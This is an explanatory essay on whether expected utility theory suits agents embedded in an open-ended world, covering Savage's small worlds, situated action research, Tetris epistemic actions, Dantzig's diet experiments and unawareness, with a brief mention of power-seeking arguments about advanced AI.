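# Does expected utility theory fit agents that are part of the world they act in?

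## What does expected utility theory say, and what does it take as given?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between options when their outcomes are uncertain. An agent estimates how likely each option's possible outcomes are and how much it wants each one. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The idea grew out of eighteenth-century debates about the value of gambles. Frank Ramsey derived it from axioms about preference in 1926, as did John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and Leonard Savage in 1954. It remains the prevailing theory of how rational agents pursue their ends.

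Critics think expected utility theory describes the wrong kind of agent. They say real agents learn what their options are partly by acting, cannot list everything that might happen, and live among others who respond to what they do. The dispute matters for advanced AI because a well-known argument for its danger treats a very capable system as an agent with one fixed goal, which power and resources would help it achieve whatever the goal is. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, replies that no agent in an open-ended world could work like that. If he is right, the argument needs a different foundation.

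### An umbrella, worked through

Decision theorists break a problem into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the agent can do. States are features of the world outside the agent's control that affect how things turn out, defined so that exactly one of them is true. Outcomes are the things the agent cares about for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Her acts are taking it and leaving it, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are getting wet, staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and staying dry with her hands free.

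The theory also uses credences and a utility function. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose the walker's credence in rain is 0.3 and her utilities are as follows.

| | Rain (credence 0.3) | No rain (credence 0.7) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying it: 8 | dry, carrying it: 8 | 8 |
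| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 7 |

The last column comes from the formula at the centre of the theory, here in essentially the form that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives it:

EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the states s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in a state, and U is her utility function. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. So she should take it. Leaving it would be better only if her credence in rain were below 0.2.

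Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, which need not be for pleasure or self-interest. A person may prefer giving to charity over an expensive dinner. Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

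But the numbers represent more than a ranking. If carrying an umbrella were worth 6 to the walker instead of 8, she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving it would now win by 7 to 6. A change of scale makes no difference. If every original utility is doubled and then increased by 5, taking the umbrella still wins, by 21 to 19. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the warmer of two days on average is the same on both scales.

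### Where the numbers come from

Nobody walks about with an 8 for umbrellas in her head. The usual way to earn the numbers is to start from preferences and show that, if they hang together well enough, suitable numbers must exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, meaning prospects that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Their axioms, in the form now common, are these:

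- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. It does not matter what C is.

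A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey axioms of this kind chooses as if it maximised expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the exact statement. If the agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another if and only if the first has at least as high an expected utility. Any other utility function for which this holds differs only in its zero point and unit.

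The umbrella example shows roughly why. Suppose "wet" is worth 0 and "dry, hands free" is worth 10. By continuity, there is some gamble between the two that the walker finds exactly as good as carrying the umbrella for certain. If that gamble is an 80% chance of staying dry with her hands free and a 20% chance of getting wet, carrying the umbrella is worth 8. Independence lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with the gamble between best and worst that the agent finds equally good. However complicated the lottery was, it then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. An agent that obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by that chance. Leaving the umbrella at home offers a 70% chance of the best outcome, and taking it is as good as an 80% chance, which is the same comparison as between expected utilities of 7 and 8.

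Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage derived an agent's credences, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. Roughly, an agent thinks rain more likely than snow if it would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow. Enough comparisons of this sort, together with further axioms, determine a single credence function along with the utility function. The derivation requires many imaginary acts, because for every outcome, however specific, Savage needed an act that produces it in every state. The psychologists Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that this would include an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

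The theorems do not show that a rational agent has to obey the axioms. That needs a separate argument, and the best known one appeals to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent certainly worse off. The theorems also do not show that the agent really has the credences and utilities in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent that can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and following some other rule. An agent whose choices fit the theory, whatever goes on inside it, is called an as-if maximiser.

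Some decision theorists hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. Others, including many economists, regard it as a convenient summary of preferences. On the second view, the walker counts as valuing the umbrella at 8 because of what she would choose, so the fact that 8 is more than 7 doesn't explain why she takes it.

### A standard, a description and a prediction

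People put the theory to three different uses, and many disputes about it come from confusing them.

One use of expected utility theory is as a standard for choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as part of a minimal account of rationality, concerned with whether an agent's attitudes cohere, not whether its values are good or its beliefs reasonable. By this standard, a walker who loves getting soaked makes no mistake by leaving the umbrella at home.

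Economists have often used the theory to describe behaviour as well. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that it does this poorly in many real-life situations. Their findings do not settle how people ought to choose, since people may choose badly. The theory also has trouble explaining choices, according to *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book of that name. If utility only records what someone chooses, then citing her utilities cannot explain what caused the choice and is of limited help in predicting the next one. To explain choices, the theorist needs a richer notion of utility, which the representation theorems do not supply.

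For AI, expected utility theory matters most as a prediction about how capable agents will behave. Bales examines an argument that artificial general intelligence (systems at least roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks) will behave as if it maximised expected utility. The argument's premise is that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will all help remove incoherence that hurts performance. The prediction concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require any machine to store a utility function or multiply credences by utilities. Bales rejects the argument as it stands, though he allows that such pressures may push systems some way towards maximising expected utility.

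He adds a problem that would remain even if the prediction were true. For any course of behaviour, one can write down a utility function that assigns a positive number to each thing the agent did and zero to everything it might have done instead, so any agent can be described as a maximiser. "It will maximise expected utility" therefore rules out nothing without a further claim about what the agent's utilities and credences are like. That seems right, and it means that much of the prediction's content must come from the further claim.

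Separating these uses makes it easier to see what a given argument can show. Finding that no walker calculates expected utilities would be evidence about how walkers make decisions, but it wouldn't refute the theory as a standard for how they should choose. Likewise, a proof that coherent agents behave as if they maximise expected utility doesn't show that any particular machine will be coherent.

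### What the model holds fixed

The rows, columns and numbers of the umbrella table were given from the start. Much of the criticism concerns what has to happen before anyone can draw such a table. The usual model takes as given a list of states, fixed utilities, an agent outside the problem, computation that uses no time or resources, and an environment that does not reason about the agent.

Expected utility theory takes the possible states of the world as given. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers the theory essentially correct for agents who are aware of all their options and every relevant possibility, and who can judge precisely how probable and desirable these are. He thinks people are rarely in that position, and that when they are not, the theory is inapplicable rather than false. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage himself thought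 the theory valid only in what he called a small world.

Expected utility theory requires an agent to have utilities before she chooses, but sometimes she cannot. Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing. The relevant tastes don't exist yet, because she will learn what to appreciate by practising whichever she chooses. Savage's version is stricter, because it also requires an outcome to be worth the same in every state. Someone considering health insurance may value an extra thousand pounds more, or less, when ill than when well. To apply the theory, she must do something few people could, which is to describe the outcomes in enough detail that her health could not change their worth, including the help she could expect from friends and public services.

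The table has no entry for the agent. The theory assumes that her thinking takes no time, uses no resources and affects the world only through the act she picks. More strongly, it assumes that the ideal agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from her own beliefs. A problem with two acts and two states takes little computation. But thirty independent yes-or-no facts about the world make more than a billion states, and a full table needs a column for each.

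The last assumption is easy to miss in the umbrella case, because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. But buying a generous insurance policy may make someone less careful with candles, and so make a fire more likely. The starkest case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor who is right nine times in ten lets a player take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that he would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both.

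Suppose utility is measured in dollars. If the player lets his credence about the closed box depend on what he chooses, he expects $900,000 from taking it alone and $101,000 from taking both. If he uses the formula above, which gives each state the same credence under either choice, he expects exactly $1,000 more from taking both, whatever those credences are. Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory lets credences in states vary with acts, and it favours taking the closed box alone. Causal decision theorists favour taking both. Expected utility theory is therefore a family of theories, and an objection to one of these assumptions may not apply to some of them.

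### Situated, embedded, interactive

Three words recur in the criticism, and they mean different things.

A situated agent chooses in the course of an activity, relying on its surroundings as well as on an inner model. The walker is already out when the sky darkens. She sees other people heading for a café and follows them, without ever listing her options. Decision theorists can accept this. Bradley starts from the observation that decision problems typically arise within ongoing projects and responsibilities, which together with the environment supply the agent's resources, information and often the standards for judging outcomes.

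An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world and made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea in *Embedded Agency* with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that world because it contains her, and her own future decisions are among the facts about it.

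Their formal example of an Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment and plans to maximize expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Any physical agent, by contrast, is an Emmy, however its designers model it.

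Interactive knowledge is what an agent gains or holds only by acting on things and people that respond, such as a cyclist's feel for how far to lean or a negotiator's sense of what the other side will accept. Heylighen comes close to this when he argues that thinking harder about what one already knows yields less and less, and that an agent has to test its ideas against the world to get fresh data. He also objects that classical decision theory starts by separating what an agent knows from what it values, whereas in living things the two evolved together and an animal learns what it needs to learn. A defender of the theory could reply to the point about testing that "try it and see" is an act like any other and can have its own row in the table. That reply works as long as the agent can say beforehand what it might see.

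## What do agents know through acting that a table of options leaves out?

Someone using an unfamiliar photocopier can press a button to find out what it does. From the 1970s on, some philosophers, anthropologists and AI researchers argued that most everyday action does not begin with anything like a table of options. They mainly opposed the view, then standard in AI, that an intelligent agent builds a plan from an inner model of the world and then carries it out.

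Expected utility theory ranks acts, and following a habit or improvising can count as an act, so the theory doesn't require agents to plan in this way. The evidence against planning therefore bears on the theory only where the theory also requires the agent to know her options and their possible outcomes before she begins.

### Instructions for a photocopier

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised "expert help system". The system's designers assumed that a user comes with a goal, such as making two-sided copies of a bound document, and that the machine can plan how to reach it and display the steps in order. Suchman videotaped first-time users, who worked in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing.

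The sessions rarely followed either the users' plan or the machine's, according to the summary in *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013). The copier could register a few events, such as a button press or an opened cover, but not the users' talk or puzzled looks. When the display went back to an earlier instruction, the users had to guess whether this meant they should copy the next page or that they had got the last step wrong. A person standing beside them would have noticed the confusion and cleared it up.

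Suchman opens her report by comparing two navigators, an example she takes from earlier anthropologists. The European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the hull. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's.

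On this view, plans are still useful in the way that maps are. Suchman argues that a map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have the terrain in front of her. But the traveller has to match the map to the terrain herself.

A designer may not be able to close the gap by writing down more background knowledge. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write out a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood by it. Each time he asked for more precision, the task grew, until the students gave up and called it impossible. In her view, every explanation the students wrote added something further to explain, so they were not copying out a list that already existed in the speakers' heads.

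She borrows another example from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A man dashes out of his office. If someone stops him and asks whether he believed that the floor continued beyond the door, he will say yes, though he hadn't thought about it. A decision theorist can easily accept this, since on many accounts a credence is only a disposition to act, and the man acted as if the floor was there. The example is more awkward for anyone who has to list the relevant beliefs in advance, as the copier's designers did.

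Suchman's copier study is strong evidence that someone has to interpret instructions on the spot, but weaker evidence about how much planning that person does. Some of the trouble came from how little the machine could detect, and a helper who could see and hear might have coped using the same plan.

### Acting without an inner model

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987), two researchers at MIT, tried to show that a program could do without plans. Their program, Pengi, plays a video game in what looks like a planned way but has no explicit model of the game's world. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and either side can kick a block to make it slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Pengi picks things out by their part in what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me", rather than keeping a record of each bee and block. One rule therefore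 covers any bee that is chasing the penguin.

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) answers a critic who had argued that a system with a stored response for every situation would need an impossibly large table. The critic's example was stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman replied with a small program called Blockhead, which copies the rightmost stack of blocks it can see. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Blockhead's moves were chosen by a circuit of 152 logic gates, which chose correctly in every arrangement.

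Blockhead moves a few visual markers around the scene. It puts one on the block it has to copy next and another on a loose block with the same letter. It moves a third marker to the top of whatever is piled on the loose block. If anything is there, Blockhead moves the top item to the table and checks again. Once the loose block is clear, Blockhead puts it on the new stack and moves the first marker up one block. The program never registers which blocks were in the pile, so it treats a vast number of arrangements as the same.

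In the umbrella example, thirty yes-or-no facts would have given the walker's table more than a billion columns. Blockhead shows that an agent can act well without filling them in. But Chapman also says that most of the work of designing such a system is finding and exploiting the regularities of its task, and he did that work himself for Blockhead. He concedes that Pengi handles only its own game, doesn't improve with practice and fails in some kinds of new situations, and that many tasks do need plans. So a good policy can be far smaller than the table that would justify it, but somebody still has to find it, and expected utility is one way to judge whether the policy they found is good.

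Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, made a similar case with robots. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he described machines built in layers, each linking sensing directly to movement. In one robot the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found cans drove Herbert up to one and stopped, without sending any signal to the arm. The arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning. Brooks concluded that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. This works well for things within range of the sensors, but a robot that had to skip the offices it had cleared of cans yesterday would need some record of them.

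Dreyfus thought that human expertise works without explicit models too. He argued that beginners follow rules, whereas experts see what the situation calls for. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own, though the arithmetic should have got in the way if he had been comparing moves by conscious reasoning. But one player's result doesn't show what his brain was computing. It also leaves open whether his choices fitted expected utility theory, since an expert who just sees the right move may still choose as if he were maximising expected utility.

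### Turning a piece to see where it fits

Some of the best measurements of how acting can help people think come from the video game Tetris. Shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen ten squares wide. The player can rotate each shape or shift it sideways, and a row disappears when it is full. The game is fast and gets faster, so one would expect good players not to waste moves.

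Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded Tetris players' keystrokes and found many moves that looked wasted. They compared the players with a program that decides where a piece should go and then takes the shortest route there. A piece with four orientations is equally likely to start and end in any of them, so the program would turn it 1.5 times on average. People turned pieces more than the program would, and occasionally began within a tenth of a second, before the whole piece had come into view.

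Kirsh and Maglio argue that many of these turns help the player think. They call an action epistemic if its main purpose is to make thinking quicker, easier or more reliable, and pragmatic if its main purpose is to bring a physical goal closer. Turning a piece on the screen took as little as 100 milliseconds, while turning it mentally took roughly 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in a pilot study of three players. Rotating a piece that is still half hidden also reveals its shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner, and players did this more often when neither the visible part nor its column identified the shape.

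Players also sometimes moved a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it straight to the bottom, which is even harder to explain as progress towards the goal. They did this in about 1% of such drops, apparently to count the columns. Intermediate players usually dropped pieces from about 13 squares up, but the average was 19 after this check. The check is most useful from higher up, where it is easier to misjudge the column.

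Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argues that the categories of epistemic and pragmatic action overlap so much that they may not be types of action in the same sense. Kirsh and Maglio accept that one move can be both, which makes it hard to say how common epistemic actions are.

Later studies disagree about whether better players do more of this. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, followed two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. For the player they report on in detail, the share of pieces with unnecessary rotations rose from 4% to 5% and then to 7%. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, recorded 173 games by 59 players, some of them far more skilled than these beginners, and found that the best players make almost no such moves. In a game that scored over a million points,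 one player placed 1,281 pieces without moving any of them to the wall and back.

Both findings could be right. Extra moves may become more common while a player is learning and then fade as the mental work gets faster, and Destefano and colleagues see this pattern in some of their own measures. On that account, players get information from the screen or work it out in their heads, whichever takes less effort at the time. But their version of the game showed each piece in full from the start, so it couldn't test the early rotations, which are among Kirsh and Maglio's clearest cases.

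### When a simple rule beats an optimiser

Sometimes an agent can take a quick look at the world instead of calculating. In other cases it could calculate but would do better to follow a simple rule. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls a simple rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment where someone uses it. This is related to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, but Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that a simple rule can be more accurate than an attempt to optimise.

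One of his favourite examples is investment. Under the standard theory, an investor estimates how each asset will perform and how the assets move together, then calculates the best mix. The simple alternative is to put an equal share into each. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two approaches in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), using fourteen models and seven sets of market data. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, on the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio, or on the amount of trading needed.

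The models lost because of errors in their estimates. With 25 assets, a full optimiser needs 350 estimates, made up of 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. It also tends to put more money into assets that looked best in the data by chance. The equal split ignores the data, so it is wrong in a steady way that chance errors in the data don't affect. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard optimising strategy would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data.

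This result is easy to overstate, because expected utility theory doesn't tell an investor to treat shaky estimates as facts. If she allowed properly for her uncertainty, she might end up close to an equal split anyway. Several of the fourteen models were designed to allow for such uncertainty, but they weren't consistently better than the equal split either. So the defender is right in principle, but the investor would need well-judged initial credences, which the theory doesn't supply. The equal split does well when data are scarce and no asset is obviously terrible, and an investor has to know something about her situation to tell whether these conditions hold.

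### The cheapest adequate diet

Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, examines the limits of optimisation in his 2026 book, *The Irrational Decision*. He traces the idea that rational choice means mathematical optimisation back to the 1940s, when wartime computing made it look practical. Reboot's review of the book, *How We Became (Ir)rational*, describes his argument as a case against overextending a useful tool. In an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, he discusses why optimisation works for microchips and fails for diets.

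The diet was an early test of the simplex method. In 1945 the economist George Stigler published his search for the cheapest combination of foods that would meet a person's nutritional needs for a year. Using a clever shortcut, he found a diet that cost $39.93 at 1939 prices. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls how his new method was applied to the same data in 1947. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days solving a system of nine equations in 77 unknowns. The true minimum was $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's figure. Recht's complaint is that the cheapest diet was a year of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans.

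George Dantzig then tried optimisation on himself. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, so he entered data on more than 500 foods into a computer to find the most filling diet under 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by a food's weight without its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his source listed vinegar as containing no water. He took vinegar off the list, and the second menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The next morning he stirred four into a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements had set no upper limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three. The third menu included two pounds of bran a day, and the fourth, with a limit on bran, included two pounds of molasses.

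His wife Anne ended the experiment. She had been reading the menus, found some good ideas in them, and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds. The computer's plans were useful in much the way Suchman says plans are, as material for someone who could see the kitchen and knew him.

Recht proposes a test for whether optimisation suits a problem, which Kun (2026) summarises in a mixed review. It must be possible to measure success unambiguously, and the measure must be stable over time. The people affected must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and someone must be able to state the problem as one of optimisation. Dantzig's diet failed the first condition because dry weight was a poor measure of what he wanted from dinner. Kun, who works on compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions), points out that passing the test isn't enough.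 The speed and memory use of compiled code can be measured, but compilers still rely mostly on rules of thumb because time is short.

Kun's main complaint is that Recht's argument has little to do with computers. Kun also thinks Recht raises a more interesting question than the one he answers, which is what the other ways of knowing are. One modest answer may be trying things out, as Dantzig did when he learned from tasting his breakfast broth that his diet needed a limit on salt.

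### A benchmark for judging decisions

In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) defends the theory against critics who reject it as unrealistic. She thinks they mistake a method for a description of how people decide. People do break the axioms, but researchers can still use the theory as a benchmark, meaning the best that an ideal agent could do with the same information. They can then measure how far people fall short of it, and how much a chart or a forecast would help. Researchers who are unsure of the right utility function can try several and see whether the answer changes. She argues that anyone who calls a decision good or bad is assuming some decision problem, and that it is better to state it openly.

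This is a good answer to the complaint that chess masters and copier users don't calculate expected utilities. Dantzig's story also supports her remark that people learn a lot just from trying to formalise a problem, because each absurd menu showed him something he had left out.

Hullman is less convincing when she says that people who can't define a right answer shouldn't be evaluating decisions. Dantzig knew at once that the broth was a mistake, even though it was an excellent choice by the only measure he had written down. A benchmark also needs someone who can list the states and outcomes. A researcher can list them for an experiment because she designed the task, but perhaps nobody can when someone takes up a new skill or starts a difficult conversation.

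### What is it worth to try something?

Decision theory has a standard way to handle acting in order to learn. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation, minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

V = Σₒ Cr(o) × maxₐ EU(a given o) − maxₐ EU(a)

The sum runs over the agent's possible observations o, and maxₐ means the value of the best act available. The walker with a credence of 0.3 in rain does best to take her umbrella, which is worth 8. Suppose she can first check a perfect forecast. If it predicts rain, she will take the umbrella and get 8, and if it doesn't, she will leave it and get 10. Before looking, she can expect 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. The forecast is worth 1.4 to her, so she should check it if the trouble of doing so lowers her utility by less than that. If checking is no trouble and changes nothing else, its value can't be negative,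 because she can always ignore the forecast and do what she would have done anyway.

Kirsh and Maglio consider this approach and find that it fits much of what their players did. Players rotated a piece early when there was more to learn about it, and they checked the column when a mistake was more likely. Economists explain shopping around in the same way, using an analysis by George Stigler, who also worked on the diet. Someone who wants a camera should keep visiting shops until she expects another visit to save her less than it costs.

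The theory fits worse when the player can already see the whole piece. Its ideal agent believes everything that follows from its own beliefs, so it would already know how the piece looks from every side and would learn nothing by turning it. A human player can save most of a second by turning it. Kirsh and Maglio argue that one can't say what the turn is worth without knowing what the player is computing at that moment, which the standard theory never had to describe. A theorist can respond by treating the results of an agent's own thinking as uncertain, but this gives up the assumption that thinking takes no time or effort.

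Options that an agent discovers while acting cause a different difficulty. Destefano and colleagues describe a Tetris player who moved a T-shaped piece three squares to the right, towards a snug gap, then moved it all the way to the left and rotated it three times to complete two rows there. The player had probably settled on an acceptable spot and then noticed a better one. In Tetris, players discover such options late only because they have too little time to think. A piece dropped straight down has at most 34 possible resting places, and a faster thinker could have compared them all at the start.

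Dantzig's case is harder for the theory. To calculate the value of tasting the broth, he would have had to include "unbearably salty" among the things he might observe. But his model did not include salt, and if he had thought of it, he could have set a limit without tasting anything.

A defender of the theory can point out that Dantzig started with four cubes rather than 200, presumably because he knew that untested menus can go wrong. He could have some credence that this menu would go wrong without knowing how, and that was enough to justify a small first trial. Similarly, someone who usually manages with new machines can reasonably expect to manage with a new copier. So the theory can support improvising or count against it, depending on how improvising has tended to go. It gives much less guidance on what to look out for once someone has begun, which is a large part of what a skilled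 navigator or cook knows.

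## Can possible outcomes and values be listed in advance?

Leonard Savage did not think anyone could apply his axioms to life as a whole. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". The first, taken to the extreme, would mean choosing a policy for the rest of one's life, in every detail, in the light of every way the world might be. Savage called this ridiculous and thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. They have to reduce each problem to a small world whose states and outcomes they can list. He had no rule for choosing the small world and left it to judgement and experience.

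Both critics and defenders of the theory cite the picnic remark. Savage's son Sam notes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that it appears in *Radical Uncertainty*, a book critical of this kind of reasoning, and in his own *The Flaw of Averages*.

### One walk, three small worlds

The choice of small world can change which act has the higher expected utility. For the walker with a credence of 0.3 in rain, taking her umbrella was worth 8 and leaving it was worth 7. Suppose she now remembers that half of all rain comes with wind strong enough to wreck an umbrella, which would leave her wet (worth 0). Taking it is then worth only 0.15 × 8 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8, so she should leave it at home. Suppose she also remembers that one dry day in seven is scorching, and that on those days taking the umbrella is worth 10 because of its shade, while leaving it is worth only 8. Taking it is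 now worth 7 overall and leaving it 6.8, so she should take it.

| What the walker lists | Take the umbrella | Leave it at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain or no rain | 8 | 7 |
| Rain and wind | 6.8 | 7 |
| Rain, wind and fierce sun | 7.0 | 6.8 |

An outcome in a small world is usually a gamble in a larger one. In the first table, she valued taking the umbrella in the rain at 8, but it was an even chance of 8 or 0. If she had valued it at 4, the average, the first table would have agreed with the second. Savage recognized this problem and gave the example of a man named Jones, who is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his money. Jones can't be sure how much he would enjoy either car, although the choice looks like one between three certain pleasures. The convertible is worth having only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying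 either car if someone in his family fell ill.

So a small world gives the right answer if its numbers already average correctly over everything it leaves out. The walker would need the larger table to check this. In practice, she can sensibly add a few details and see whether the answer changes, but she has to guess which details are worth adding.

Shafer (1986) drew a stronger conclusion in *Savage Revisited*. He argued that people construct small worlds, and that an expected utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, comparing someone's problem with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be good. On this view, the walker has three analogies and needs some other reason to prefer one.

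### Why large worlds are different

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that most economists have forgotten Savage's warning. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, he calls a world large if people cannot plan for some situations until they face them. He argues that Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility theory with Bayes' rule for learning, does not solve the general problem of choosing rationally in such a world. Under Bayes' rule, an agent discards the states that new evidence rules out and scales up her credences in the others in proportion.

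Binmore starts by asking where an agent's first credences come from. Savage's axioms require only that they be consistent, and someone can be consistently wrong. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected the agent to imagine every course that future evidence might take and ask what her gut feeling would be after each one. If her answers conflicted, she would adjust them until they were consistent. Savage similarly reconsidered and changed his own choices among some gambles when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they broke his axioms.

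Once she has finished, a single set of starting credences sums up her work, and Bayes' rule merely saves her from having to remember all the answers. In a large world she can't finish, so when something happens whose implications she never examined, she has good reason to think again, and she may reasonably end up with credences that Bayes' rule would not have given her.

Binmore compares people who use the theory everywhere to someone who measures triangles in a field and concludes that the earth is flat. But he would keep the theory for games, where the rules list the moves, and for statistical problems where similar starting credences have worked before. His argument is convincing against the claim that the Bayesian method is the only rational one. It is less helpful to someone who has just been surprised, because the advice to think again doesn't specify how.

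### Possibilities nobody had thought of

When George Dantzig left salt out of his diet model, he hadn't considered that the diet might contain too much of it. Economists call this unawareness, which differs from considering a possibility and judging it unlikely.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that the standard economic model of knowledge cannot represent unawareness. Their argument, in outline, starts with an agent who is unaware of the salt problem. She can't know that she is unaware of it, because knowing that would require her to have thought of it. This is true in every state, and in the standard model an agent knows whatever is true in every state. So she knows that she lacks this knowledge. But she can't know that either, because she has never thought of the salt problem. The model can therefore represent an agent who is unsure about the salt problem,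 but not one who is unaware of it.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for revising credences after discovering a new possibility. Suppose a traveller has a credence of 0.6 that her train will be on time and 0.4 that it will be late. She then learns that the drivers may strike, which had never occurred to her, and gives that a credence of 0.1. Under the rule, she scales her other credences down to 0.54 and 0.36, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If she later rules out a strike, Bayes' rule takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it scales credences down when states are added, the reverse of how Bayes' rule scales them up when states are ruled out.

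Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preference, as Savage derived his theory. One axiom is that an agent's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts she is considering. The rule does not determine the size of the new credence, so the traveller could have given a strike 0.01 or 0.5 and kept the same ratio. It also applies only after the discovery, although a sensible person often expects surprises. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended the theory to agents who give a credence to discovering something they can't yet imagine, and a utility to whatever it turns out to be.

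The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement of rationality. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), they describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests something he hadn't thought of, that they are planning his surprise birthday party. If he thought an affair four times as likely as mere friendship, the rule requires him to keep that ratio. But a party would explain the visit and fits well with friendship, so he should lower the ratio.

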